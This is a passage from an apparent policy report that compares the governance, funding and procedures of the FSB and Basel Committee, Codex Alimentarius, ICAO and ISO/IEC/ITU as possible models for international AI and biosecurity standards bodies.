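The FSB's decisions are not binding, and its plenary works by consensus, without voting. Under its articles of association, last amended in June 2025 (FSB, 2025), a member may leave at any time or stand aside from any work that does not fit its own law or policy. The FSB reviews members' progress, fills gaps that no other standard-setter covers and reports to the G20. It also publishes an annual list of banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. Supervisors require these banks to hold extra capital, under a method that the Basel Committee designed.

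At first the FSB was a set of meetings with staff on the BIS's payroll, and it had no legal existence. In 2012 it proposed to put itself on what the FSB (2018) calls an "enduring organisational footing", with more capacity and resources. The G20 leaders endorsed a revised charter at their summit in Los Cabos, Mexico, that June. The members decided to proceed gradually. On 28 January 2013 they formed a not-for-profit association under the Swiss Civil Code, a legal form also open to sports clubs, instead of negotiating a treaty.

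On the same day, the new association signed a five-year agreement with the BIS, which it could not have done before it had legal personality. The FSB (2026) sets out the terms in its accounts for the year to March 2026. The agreement renews for another five years unless one side gives at least a year's notice before the term ends. The current term runs to January 2028, so either side would have to give notice by January 2027 to stop the next renewal. The FSB sends the BIS a budget proposal each year within a five-year budget framework.

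The FSB cost 15.2 million Swiss francs that year, and the BIS paid 98 per cent of it. The International Monetary Fund and Hong Kong's monetary authority covered the rest by contributing staff. The secretariat had 37.6 full-time-equivalent staff at the end of March 2026. FATF spends a similar amount on more than twice as many people. BIS salaries are free of Swiss income tax, but the United States taxes its citizens wherever they work, so the BIS reimburses American staff to keep pay equal. This came to 1.6 million francs, over a tenth of the FSB's cost. The BIS also provides offices, computers, accounting and personnel services free of charge, none of which is included in the total.

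Legal personality gave the FSB only limited independence from the BIS. The FSB now has audited accounts, written rules on who may sign for it, and a secretary general whose duty is to the FSB alone. Legal personality also allowed it to act as founder of the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, a Swiss body that oversees identification codes for companies in financial transactions, and it keeps the right to appoint or remove the foundation's directors. But its staff still have contracts with the BIS, and it has no assets, revenue or bank balance of its own. Anyone who sued it successfully would have nothing to collect, and the BIS has promised only "reasonable efforts" to support it in such a case.

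The FSB can sign and end agreements, but without the BIS it could not pay its staff for even a month. A separate legal identity gives a hosted body the right to leave, but that right is of little use until the body has its own funding.

The FSB has begun to address AI where it affects finance. In June 2026 it published draft sound practices for adopting AI responsibly, and in August its chair warned about risks from frontier AI models in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). Canada has proposed a similar board for technology.

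### Who writes the rules and who follows them

Countries can join the Basel Committee and the FSB only if existing members admit them. The Basel Committee considers how important a country's banks are to international stability, and the governors and heads of supervision decide. Until 2009 its members came from about a dozen countries, nearly all rich. After the financial crisis, which had started in the United States and Europe, excluding China, India and Brazil was hard to defend. All three joined in 2009, along with most of the other G20 members that had been outside, and the committee expanded again in 2014. The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* page lists 45 members from 28 jurisdictions. The FSB included all the G20 countries when the leaders created it.

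Well over a hundred countries are not members of the Basel Committee. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, a chapter on the committee's informal character, notes that non-members also put its standards into their laws, although the committee is not an international organisation and its agreements are not a source of law. No one formally requires them to do this, but the IMF and the World Bank assess countries' bank supervision against the committee's core principles, rating agencies notice the results, and a bank from a country with weak supervision may struggle to open a branch in New York or London.

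Outsiders complain that the Committee's members wrote these rules with their own banks in mind. Under the first accord, a bank needed no capital against a loan to the government of an OECD country, but it needed the full 8 per cent against a foreign-currency loan to most other governments. A loan to a bank outside the OECD needed the full 8 per cent if it ran for more than a year, but only a fifth of that if it was shorter. Critics later argued that this encouraged the short-term lending to Thailand and its neighbours that foreign banks pulled back in the crisis of 1997. Later accords raised a different worry, that poor countries would use their few supervisors to apply rules designed for very large banks with complex trading businesses.

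The Basel Committee began consulting non-members before it expanded its membership. Supervisors from outside the Group of Ten helped write its core principles for bank supervision in 1997. Its Basel Consultative Group now includes authorities from countries such as Angola, Ghana, Peru and Vietnam, and learns of new initiatives early. The FSB runs six regional consultative groups that bring its members together with authorities from about 70 other jurisdictions. These groups held ten in-person meetings in the year to March 2026.

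Those groups let outsiders speak but leave the decision to members. Other FSB figures suggest that outsiders' influence is limited. In the same year the FSB held one public consultation, which drew nine published responses. Its secretariat was 72 per cent European, with the rest from the Americas and Asia and nobody from Africa. Better consultation would not fully meet the objection, because outsiders want a vote. The defence of restricted membership is that a committee of 190 countries would agree on less, and that the failure of members' banks does the most damage abroad. This is a fair argument for rules on the largest banks, but a weaker one for the core principles, because the IMF and the World Bank also judge small countries against them.

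The host can also affect who takes part. FATF's own members suspended Russia, and FATF's host, the OECD, had no part in the decision. At the Basel Committee, suspension by the BIS was enough to keep the Central Bank of Russia out, though the bank is still on the committee's membership list, with a note that it has no access to any BIS meetings or services. At the FSB, the Russian authorities agreed not to attend.

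### What depends on this host in particular

Few hosts could fund the bodies they house the way the BIS does. Its income comes from central banks' deposits, and central banks mostly earn their own money and do not depend on a yearly vote in parliament. An organisation funded by members' dues could promise a five-year budget only if its members committed their dues for as long. An endowment might come closer to the BIS's arrangement, although somebody would have to provide the capital. Covering the FSB's present annual cost would take about 380 million francs, assuming a return of 4 per cent after inflation.

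The officials on these bodies also have an unusual amount in common. Bank supervisors do much the same job in every country, use the same ratios and meet several times a year for as long as they hold their posts. Secondees move between the secretariat and their home agencies. Central bankers value their distance from day-to-day politics, which helps explain why American and Chinese officials still sit on the BIS's board together. AI policy has no profession as old or as uniform. It draws on computer scientists, security officials, trade negotiators and company staff, who often disagree about what the main risk is.

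Members of the Basel Committee can also act at home without anyone else's approval. Supervisors already have the legal power to make a bank hold more capital or stop it from paying a dividend. The committee's record is best where members could use such powers and worst where they needed others' consent. In the EU, capital rules have to pass the European Parliament and the member governments, neither of which took part in the Basel negotiations. In the United States, agencies have to publish a proposal and answer the industry's objections, and a new president can replace the officials who agreed to the standard. An AI standards body would meet this difficulty sooner, since few governments have an agency that can order a developer to change a model or delay a release, and its members would mostly have to ask others to act.

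## The Codex Alimentarius Commission under the FAO and WHO

The Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex) sets international standards for food safety and quality, such as how much of a pesticide may remain on an apple and which oils a producer may sell as olive oil. Nearly every country has a vote on these standards, whereas most countries that follow the standards of FATF and the Basel Committee have no vote on those. Two UN agencies host Codex, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in Rome and WHO in Geneva.

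### One commission with two parents

In the 1950s every country had its own food laws, and an exporter could lose a shipment abroad for reasons that had little to do with safety. Some European countries started a common food code in 1958, and in 1961 they asked FAO and WHO to take over the work. FAO's conference of all its member states created the Commission that year. According to FAO's *Codex Alimentarius Commission* page, WHO's executive board and a joint conference on food standards added their recommendations in 1962, and the Commission first met in June 1963. Its purpose is to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. WHO was responsible for health and FAO for farm trade, which helps explain why the two agencies shared the work.

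The founders needed no new treaty because FAO's constitution already allowed its conference to set up commissions. The governing bodies of FAO and WHO adopted the statutes. Codex has no legal personality, and both agencies must confirm changes to its rules of procedure.

Any member of FAO or WHO can join the Commission by notifying the head of either agency. The Codex Alimentarius Commission (2026) counts 188 countries and the European Union as members, and 243 other organisations as observers. The United States left WHO in January 2026, but it is still a member of FAO, which allowed its delegates to take part in the Commission's session that July.

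The Codex secretariat works at FAO's headquarters. The Codex Alimentarius page *Codex Secretariat* lists six food standards officers, three more on loan from South Korea and Singapore, a junior officer from Japan, and nine support staff and consultants. The total is 20 people including the Secretary, Sarah Cahill, whom the heads of FAO and WHO appointed jointly, which is less than a quarter of FATF's staff.

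FAO and WHO pay for the secretariat mainly from their regular budgets, which come from members' assessed contributions, so no government receives a separate bill for Codex. FAO has long paid the larger part. The plan for 1968-69 was for FAO to contribute $416,000 and WHO $175,000, but WHO then offered only $42,000 a year. The Codex Alimentarius Commission recorded that FAO's head felt obliged to reconsider FAO's contribution too, to keep the two in proportion. The programme ended up with $402,000, which was $189,000 less than planned, and WHO's cut accounted for $91,000 of that shortfall.

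In the 2010s the Codex budget was roughly $9 million for each two-year period, and FAO provided about four-fifths of it. According to *Informe de participación 47ª Sesión de la Comisión del Codex Alimentarius* (Lasso Cruz and Díaz, 2024), a report by two Costa Rican officials, the Commission urged its members in November 2024 to press both agencies for a permanent increase of $2 million and a one-off payment of $2.1 million. It also asked the heads of the two agencies to look for a more equitable way to fund Codex. FAO's *Adjustments to the Programme of Work and Budget 2026-27* (2025) gave Codex an extra $0.5 million and shielded it from further savings. This was well short of the request, but generous in a budget that abolished 177 posts across the organisation.

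### Host governments and expert panels

Member governments do most of the drafting in committees, because a staff of twenty could not write and maintain several hundred standards. Each committee has a host country that supplies the chair and pays for the meetings. Canada hosts the committee on food labelling, the United States the one on food hygiene, and China those on food additives and pesticide residues. Codex Alimentarius' *How is Codex financed?* counts hosting as a contribution in kind.

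The arrangement keeps the central budget small, but it favours governments that can afford to host committees. An older encyclopedia entry, *Codex Alimentarius*, complained that rich countries headed all the major committees. That is no longer true, since China now hosts two, but governments still compete to be hosts. Spain and South Korea both wanted to take over the committee on fish, which Norway had led for 60 years. Spain won the Commission's secret ballot in July 2026, according to Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Codex Alimentarius*, a law firm's report on the session.

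FAO and WHO convene panels of scientists, separate from the committees' delegates, to assess the science. The scientists serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. The oldest panel, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), has met since 1956, and others cover pesticide residues and microbes. For an additive, JECFA typically estimates how much a person could eat every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The Codex committee then proposes limits for particular foods that should keep people below that amount. Because the panels are formally outside Codex, governments can vote against a proposed limit but cannot vote to change the scientific findings behind it.

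### Eight steps to a standard

A new standard goes through eight steps:

1. The Commission approves a member's proposal for new work.
2. The secretariat arranges for a first draft, often from a working group of interested members.
3. Members and observers comment in writing.
4. The responsible committee discusses the draft and the comments.
5. The Commission, which meets once a year, adopts the text provisionally.
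6. Members and observers comment again.
7. The committee discusses the text again.
8. The Commission adopts the final standard.

If the first round leaves little to argue about, the Commission can skip steps 6 and 7.

Guidelines on labels such as "may contain peanuts" took seven years to get through this procedure. Companies use these warnings when a product might accidentally contain traces of an allergen. Few countries had rules on when a warning was justified, so cautious firms put one on almost everything, and many people with allergies stopped paying attention. The Commission approved work on allergen labels in July 2019. The labelling committee needed a scientific basis for a threshold, so FAO and WHO convened allergy specialists, who began meeting in late 2020. For each major allergen, they proposed a reference dose, the amount of protein that would cause an observable reaction in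 no more than about 5 per cent of people with that allergy. The reference dose for peanuts is 2 milligrams.

The Commission adopted the general rules on allergen labels in November 2024, but members needed longer to agree on precautionary warnings. Henderson (2026) reports in *Codex Adopts Internationally Harmonized Precautionary Allergen Labeling at CAC49* that the guidelines on these warnings passed on 7 July 2026. Thailand put on record its doubt that small firms could apply the reference doses, because most of the laboratory tests are proprietary and hard to obtain.

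Seven years is slower than usual. In 2023, 70 per cent of new and revised texts, excluding numerical limits, were adopted within five years, according to the Commission's strategic plan. Sometimes a single line causes the delay. Members agreed on nearly all of a standard for saffron, but not on whether the label should name the country of harvest, which matters to growers whose saffron is packed and sold by foreign companies. In 2024 the Commission decided to publish the standard with that section marked as still to come, despite reservations from Costa Rica, Gambia and South Africa. It completed the section in July 2026, and Madagascar immediately asked to reopen the same question for vanilla.

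### The trade agreement of 1995

Governments could ignore Codex standards with few consequences for three decades, until the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) took effect on 1 January 1995 as part of the new World Trade Organization. The agreement covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and diseases. Exporting countries had long suspected that governments used such rules to keep out foreign goods, so the agreement directs WTO members to base these rules on international standards where such standards exist. It names three sources: Codex for food safety, the World Organisation for Animal Health for animal diseases, and the International Plant Protection Convention for plant pests. The WTO's separate agreement on technical standards names no standards bodies.

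Codex standards are voluntary, but a government rule that conforms to one is presumed to comply with WTO law. A government may set a stricter rule if it has a scientific justification, normally a risk assessment. Another government can challenge the stricter rule before a WTO panel. If the challenge succeeds and the rule stays in place, the WTO can allow the challenger to raise tariffs on the losing country's exports.

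### Plants inside FAO, animals outside

The International Plant Protection Convention is a 1951 treaty with about 185 parties, and its secretariat is part of FAO. For its first four decades it had no secretariat and wrote no global standards. FAO set up the secretariat in 1992, while trade negotiators were working out the convention's role under the SPS Agreement, and the first standard followed in 1993. The best-known standard requires exporters to heat or fumigate wooden pallets and crates, because beetles travel in untreated wood.

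The IPPC's parties have their own governing commission, but they depend on FAO for staff and basic funding. In December 2025 the IPPC Secretariat (2025) reported a regular budget of $3.8 million and a donors' trust fund of $3.0 million for 2024-25. About $1.75 million of the trust fund was left, of which donors had reserved $1.25 million for particular purposes.

The World Organisation for Animal Health is older than the UN and has no host organisation. Twenty-eight states signed a treaty in 1924 to found it in Paris, after infected cattle passing through the port of Antwerp brought rinderpest, a deadly cattle disease, to Belgium in 1920. It has its own director general and collects its own dues, with each of its 183 members choosing one of six contribution levels. Members' delegates, usually their chief veterinary officers, meet every May and can revise the animal health code then. The organisation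 also recognises countries as free of certain diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease, which helps them export meat. Codex has no equivalent power to certify a country.

The trade negotiators gave the same legal weight to a commission without legal personality, a treaty secretariat inside a UN agency and a fully independent organisation. All three had broad membership and an accepted technical role, so a new body would probably not need full independence to gain a similar place in trade law.

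### Hormones and ractopamine

Once a food standard could affect the outcome of a trade dispute, governments had more reason to fight over its content. The first big fight was over hormones in beef. Many American ranchers give their cattle growth hormones, and the European Community had banned beef from treated animals, including imports, since 1989. JECFA had found the residues safe if farmers used the hormones properly, but in 1991 a majority of the Commission voted against adopting limits for them. In July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect, the Commission adopted limits for five hormones in a secret ballot, by 33 votes to 29 with seven abstentions.

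The United States and Canada challenged the European ban at the WTO the following year. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Europe was entitled to be stricter than Codex but had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment. The European Union kept the ban. From 1999 the United States and Canada imposed extra tariffs on European goods worth about $125 million a year. A 2009 settlement with the United States raised the import quota for hormone-free beef and left the ban in place.

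The vote on ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, was even closer. Farmers in the United States, Canada and Brazil used it, while the EU, China and Russia did not allow it. JECFA set a safe daily intake in 2004 and confirmed it in later reviews. The draft limits were ready for final adoption in 2008, but the Commission put off the decision until July 2012, when it adopted them by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. If one delegation had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the limits would have failed.

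Opponents of the limits argued that JECFA had relied on too little evidence, including a study of only six healthy men, and that governments could properly consider animal welfare and consumers' wishes. Supporters replied that if members could vote down a limit the scientists had found safe, Codex would no longer deserve its place in a trade agreement that requires scientific evidence. Both arguments have some force. The panel can say what dose is safe and how sure it is, but not how much uncertainty a country should accept for cheaper pork.

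The Codex vote to set a limit for ractopamine changed little in the countries that had opposed it. The EU and China kept their bans, and within months Russia was demanding proof that imported meat was free of the drug. By 2020 several of the largest American pork companies had stopped using ractopamine so that they could sell to China.

Codex aims for consensus, as FATF and the Basel Committee do, but its rules also allow a simple majority to adopt a standard. Majority voting can end a deadlock, but in 2012 it gave legal weight to limits that nearly half of the voting members voted against.

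### Paying for the science

Although the trade agreement made the expert panels more important, FAO and WHO still pay for much of the panels' work with voluntary contributions. In 2019, at its governing bodies' request, FAO was preparing options to fund the joint scientific advice programme in full. In 2024 the Commission again called for sustainable funding and asked WHO for more money. The next year WHO was making large budget cuts and told Codex that the advice would continue to depend heavily on donors, according to Food Safety News' *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve* (2025).

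Reduced funding soon led JECFA to limit its October 2025 meeting to a single contaminant, arsenic, and defer its evaluation of dioxins, as Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025) reported. FAO and WHO also postponed a meeting on veterinary drug residues. These delays hold up the standards too, because a Codex committee has no agreed basis for a limit until the panel finishes its work. In the meantime, poorer countries often have no other source of advice, while rich countries can turn to their own food agencies.

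Money also limits who takes part. Lasso Cruz and Díaz wrote that Costa Rica could not have attended the 2024 session without support from an agricultural institute for the Americas. FAO and WHO launched a trust fund two decades ago to help countries take part, with a target of $40 million, as Lewis reported for the news site SciDev.Net. The fund's second phase ran 43 projects involving 62 countries, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* page, but it relied entirely on donors and is being phased out. In 2023 only 70 members, 37 per cent of the total, replied to the secretariat's requests for written comments. An average of 71 members attended the committees on general subjects such as hygiene and labelling in 2020-23.

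Almost every country is a member and can therefore object to a standard, but a much smaller group shapes the drafts. Even so, in a 2024 survey that 134 members answered, low- and middle-income countries reported using Codex texts more than rich countries did, often as the starting point for their own laws.

### The costs of a joint home

WHO sometimes disagrees with the Commission it helps run. In July 2026 the Commission adopted guidelines on relaxing food labelling rules in emergencies, although WHO's representative wanted more discussion first and thought infant formula should be exempt from any relaxation. A Codex text can therefore carry WHO's name even though WHO had doubts about it. WHO is also writing its own guideline on ultra-processed foods, which it expects to publish in 2028. Codex members questioned WHO closely about the definitions it would use, because food regulators would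 have to choose between the WHO guideline and a Codex standard if the two conflicted.

Having two parent organisations also slows administration. FAO and WHO both review organisations that apply to become observers, and in July 2026 the Commission noted a call for the agencies to speed up these reviews. The larger delays have more to do with annual meetings and 189 members than with joint ownership. When the EU proposed general principles for assessing the risks of new kinds of food, some members doubted that there was a gap to fill, and others feared new trade barriers. The Commission declined to start the work and set up a group to report in 2027.

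Codex has moved faster on a new technology before. In 1999 it created a temporary task force on genetically modified foods, and in 2003 it adopted principles for assessing their safety, although these foods were at least as contentious then as new foods are now. The task force had one subject and a deadline, and Japan was willing to pay to host it.

### What biosecurity could borrow

A dangerous pathogen can escape from a laboratory in any country, so a biosecurity standard needs near-universal membership more than a rule for large international banks does. Such broad membership would make the procedure slower, and contested points might come to a vote as close as the one on ractopamine.

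The expert panels are easier to copy. Scientists could judge which genetic sequences or experiments are dangerous, and governments could decide what precautions to require. Food panels publish their reasoning so that others can check it. A biosecurity panel would have to keep some of its work confidential, since a detailed account of what makes a sequence dangerous could help someone misuse it. Member governments would therefore have to trust the panel more, which makes it riskier to rely on a few donors for its budget.

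The trade rules would be the hardest part to transfer. The SPS Agreement lets WTO members recognise further organisations that are open to all members, but it covers pests, diseases and contaminants that might arrive with food, animals, plants or other goods. It was not written for laboratory safety or synthetic DNA orders. It also restrains governments that are too strict but not those that are too lax, whereas biosecurity mostly needs a minimum that everyone meets.

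Food exporters often meet Codex standards because buyers in stricter countries insist on them. Synthetic DNA could work the same way if the countries with the largest markets refused to buy from suppliers that do not screen their orders. An agreed international standard would make such a restriction easier to defend at the WTO.

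## The International Civil Aviation Organization as a standards body with its own treaty

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes the technical rules for international flights, from pilots' licences to runway markings. Governments created it by treaty as a stand-alone organization with its own staff, budget and legal personality, and later tied it to the United Nations.

### The Chicago conference

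In November 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago. The war had produced long-range aircraft, new airfields and radar, but only a patchwork of prewar agreements covered flights between countries. The United States, which was building most of the world's transport planes, wanted its airlines to be free to fly where they could find passengers. Britain feared that American airlines would take over the market and asked for an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares.

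The Chicago Convention confirms that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its own airspace, so a scheduled airline needs that state's permission to fly there. Governments have mostly traded these permissions in bilateral deals, starting with an agreement between Britain and the United States in 1946.

The technical talks went much better. *Back to the Future*, an article from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), recounts how ten subcommittees drafted rules on communications, airworthiness, air traffic control and licensing within a few weeks. These drafts became the convention's annexes. Governments had little to gain from holding out on such matters, since a pilot who misreads a foreign signal endangers everyone. They could also build on 25 years of practice under the 1919 Paris convention.

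Fifty-two states signed the convention on 7 December 1944, but it could not take effect until 26 of them had ratified it. The delegates expected a long wait, so they also signed an interim agreement that set up a provisional organisation. The *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation*, as published by Lawphil, limited the organisation to three years and gave it whatever legal capacity it needed in each member's territory. The organisation could advise governments but not bind them. It opened in June 1945, settled in Montreal and was holding regional conferences when the 26th ratification arrived in March 1947. ICAO replaced it on 4 April 1947.

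ICAO became a specialised agency of the UN in October 1947. Specialised agencies keep their own treaties, members and budgets but agree to coordinate with the UN. ICAO uses the UN's common pay system, for example, instead of designing its own. The link also exposed ICAO to the UN's politics. The General Assembly approved it on condition that ICAO exclude Spain, then under Franco's dictatorship. ICAO amended its new convention to comply, and Spain stayed out until 1951. Taiwan, which manages some of Asia's busiest airspace, has no seat at ICAO today.

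### How ICAO makes a standard

Three bodies govern ICAO. The Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, normally meets every three years. It elects the Council, a group of governments with permanent representatives in Montreal. The Air Navigation Commission advises the Council on technical matters. Governments nominate the commissioners, but ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* explains that they act as independent experts once the Council has appointed them.

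A proposal often starts with a recommendation from an accident investigation. A panel of specialists from governments and industry drafts the text, and the commission reviews it and sends it to member states and international organisations for comment. After a final review, the Council can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. According to ICAO, the process typically takes about two years. It has produced more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes.

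Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 vanished in March 2014 with 239 people on board, and searchers did not know where it had come down to within thousands of kilometres. In response, the ICAO Council adopted a standard in November 2015 requiring airlines to track large aircraft over the ocean at least every 15 minutes. Airlines had until November 2018 to comply.

A new standard takes effect unless a majority of member states register disapproval, and no parliament has to ratify it. Each state must then apply the standard or notify ICAO of how its own practice differs. For amendments, the deadline for notifying is 60 days. A government can therefore opt out of almost any standard, but only openly. States have to recognise one another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if these meet ICAO's minimum standards, so other states may refuse the aircraft of a government that opts out.

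Many governments fail to report differences. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* found that just over 60 per cent of audited states had an effective system for identifying and notifying them. The other states may report no differences only because they have not checked for any.

Governments can rewrite a safety rule in two years because the founders put the technical detail in annexes, but changing the convention itself takes far longer. In 2016 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 36 members to 40, which required ratification by 128 states. Centre for Aviation's *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states* (2026) reports that Ecuador became the 128th in June 2026. On 20 November the Assembly elected Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia to the new seats, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*.

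### Audits and what other states do with them

ICAO began its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999, after accidents increased in the late 1980s and 1990s. The auditors, many of them on loan from member governments, examine a country's aviation regulator rather than its airlines, which the regulator oversees. The 2022-24 audits used a list of 790 questions, such as whether the law gives inspectors access to aircraft and records. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it is rated satisfactory.

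ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members by the end of 2024. The average score, based on the 159 states it had examined since moving to continuous monitoring, was 68.7 per cent, up from 62.5 per cent in 2014. ICAO put the average at 69 per cent for 2025. Governments score highest on airworthiness (82.5 per cent) and lowest on accident investigation (56.1 per cent). They are also better at passing aviation laws than at fixing the safety problems their inspectors find.

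A country's score can change a good deal between ICAO audits. Nigeria scored 70.12 per cent in 2023 and, after correcting many of the faults, 91.45 per cent in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Major Leap in Aviation Safety with 91.45% ICAO Audit Score*. ICAO takes such gains as a sign that auditing works, although among countries it had audited more than once, 39 got worse, by an average of about 15 points, while 50 improved, by about 21.

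Audits are also infrequent. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the programme's newsletter, reports 20 audit activities in 2025, and some of the programme's activities only check earlier corrections. At that rate, ICAO would need nearly ten years to reach every member once. ICAO is considering a time limit on old results but has not decided.

ICAO publishes the scores, and when it finds a "significant safety concern" it sends the details to every member state so that each can decide how to respond. In early 2015 it found that Thailand had not properly checked its airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea quickly blocked new flights by Thai carriers. That December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), after its own review, barred Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until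 April 2025. The pressure resembles that of a FATF listing, except that governments apply it directly by refusing permission to fly.

The audits' effect on safety is harder to measure. Scheduled airlines had 85 accidents in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures, and four were fatal. ICAO compares the long fall in fatal accidents with a projection from 1975-99 rates, but aircraft, training and navigation equipment also improved over the period, so the comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the audits.

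### What independence costs

ICAO's *Budget of the Organization* (2025) sets spending at 376.6 million Canadian dollars for 2026-28, including about 120 million in 2026. The budget is roughly 90 to 100 million US dollars a year, about five times what FATF spends. Members' assessed contributions cover 89 per cent of it, and the rest comes mainly from activities such as training courses and the sale of publications. The budget pays for 566.5 posts, and staff account for 83 per cent of spending.

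That comparison overstates the cost of independence, because ICAO does much more than FATF. It works in six languages, runs regional offices and audits nearly every country. A better guide to the cost is the quarter of ICAO's budget, about 31 million Canadian dollars a year, that goes to support services. A hosted body gets many of these services from its host, as FATF does from the OECD for a small fraction of that sum.

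ICAO also depends on government contributions outside its regular budget, which in recent years have averaged 15 million Canadian dollars a year in voluntary funds, 10 million in staff and 28 million in premises. ICAO's *Financial Statements and Reports of the External Auditor* (2026) show that Canada provided premises worth 24.6 million in 2025, nine times what it paid in dues. Montreal is in effect ICAO's host, but without the control over staff or publications that a host organisation would have.

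A treaty does not guarantee that members pay on time. At the end of 2025, 43 states owed ICAO a total of about 26 million Canadian dollars. China paid 17.3 million in dues that year, more than the 13.7 million the United States paid. ICAO estimated that its full 2026-28 work plan would cost 703.5 million, nearly twice what the Assembly approved. But no outside organisation can make ICAO leave on six months' notice. A state can withdraw with a year's notice, and the treaty remains in force for the others.

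### An "ICAO for AI"

A 2026 essay in Regroup Playbook, a newsletter from the UN Foundation charity, proposes ICAO as a model for governing AI. Policymakers more often look to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The essay argues that the agency is a poor model for AI because its inspectors track scarce materials in a limited number of plants, whereas anyone can copy software.

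The essay proposes borrowing two things from aviation. The first is the division of labour that came out of the Chicago conference. All countries would agree on common safety rules and leave export controls and access to computing power to bilateral deals and smaller coalitions. The second is blame-free reporting. Aviation keeps accident investigation separate from legal liability, so pilots, airlines and manufacturers can report mistakes and near misses without fear that a court will use the reports against them. Regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. The essay suggests that AI companies with similar protection might disclose problems before the same fault causes harm elsewhere.

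ICAO's standards matter to governments because aircraft have to land, which weakens the analogy with AI. An aircraft is visible on radar, carries a registration and needs permission to enter each country, so a regulator can turn it away. But users can reach an AI model over the internet from almost anywhere, and once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. This ease of copying also weakens the nuclear analogy.

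Governments have some control over companies that sell access to their models. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and brought it back about a month later with changes. A government with a large market could similarly make access conditional on meeting an international standard. This would work less well for a small country, which might lose more than the developer would, and hardly at all for models that people download and run themselves.

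Safety would also be harder to separate from commercial rivalry in AI than in aviation. A rule about runway lights does not favour one country's airlines, but a rule that delays the release of powerful models hurts the leading developers most, and governments often justify export controls on AI chips as a safety measure. Negotiators would find it hard to agree which matters were technical.

Aviation also shows how much other countries depend on the regulator in the country where a product is made. Most accept that regulator's approval of an aircraft and do little testing of their own. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, it emerged that the FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing. China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so other countries would rely on those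 two governments in much the same way. Audits of the regulators would help if both governments let the auditors in.

Blame-free reporting looks easier to copy, though aviation's experience suggests some conditions. When the FAA started a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme. NASA removes names before sharing reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. An AI scheme would probably also need to be run by a body outside the regulator. Its investigators would need access to the developer's servers, because an AI failure, unlike a crash, may leave evidence nowhere else. Governments score worst on accident investigation in ICAO's audits, partly because many lack the money and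 staff for it.

ICAO's pace could also be a problem. Ho and colleagues listed the speed at which AI risks change among the main difficulties for an international AI standards organisation, along with persuading states to join and limiting its scope. Two years is quick for an agreement among 193 governments, but developers may release several generations of models in that time. An AI body could put general duties in its standards, such as testing for particular dangers before release, and leave the test methods to guidance that its technical staff could revise more often.

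The interim agreement of 1944 would be easier to copy than the convention. It gave governments a working organisation six months after the conference, while their parliaments were still considering the convention, and its three-year limit gave them a reason to finish ratification.

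## AI standards at ISO, the IEC and the ITU

Governments decide the rules at ICAO and Codex, but most international AI standards come from ISO and the IEC, two private associations in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies. Company engineers, consultants and academics draft the texts, and a government's influence depends largely on its ties to its national standards body.

### Two private federations and a UN agency

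The IEC began in 1906 with electrical equipment, and ISO followed in 1947 to cover most other industries. ISO has 170 member bodies, one per country, and the IEC covers almost as many countries, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). Some national bodies are government agencies, such as the Standardization Administration of China, and others are private, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a non-profit that represents the United States in both organisations. ISO is legally an association under the Swiss Civil Code, the form that the FSB chose in 2013. ISO has more than 25,000 standards and related documents, including one on producing and screening synthetic genes.

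ISO and the IEC both had reasons to write standards for computing, so in 1987 they set up a joint technical committee on information technology, known as JTC 1.

The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, started in 1865 as a telegraph union. It coordinates the use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits. It has 194 member states, and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also belong. These organisations help draft its standards, which the ITU calls recommendations, but governments make the final decision on disputed texts.

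### Secretariats on loan

JTC 1 proposed a subcommittee on AI at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, and the management boards of ISO and the IEC approved it. The subcommittee, SC 42, first met in Beijing in April 2018. It has no legal personality, and ANSI runs its secretariat. Under ISO's system, a national member volunteers to run a committee's secretariat, employs the committee manager and pays the costs. ISO's rules require the secretariat to act for all members and not for its own country. A member that wants to give up a secretariat must give 12 months' notice.

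ISO divides the work further by letting other national bodies lead the working groups. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) lists leaders of the five main groups from Ireland (two), the United States, Japan and China. National members also take turns hosting the plenary meetings, which draw about 250 people, half of them online. The experts' employers pay for their time and travel. ISO and the IEC run the ballots and edit and publish the texts, which they fund from members' subscriptions and sales of standards.

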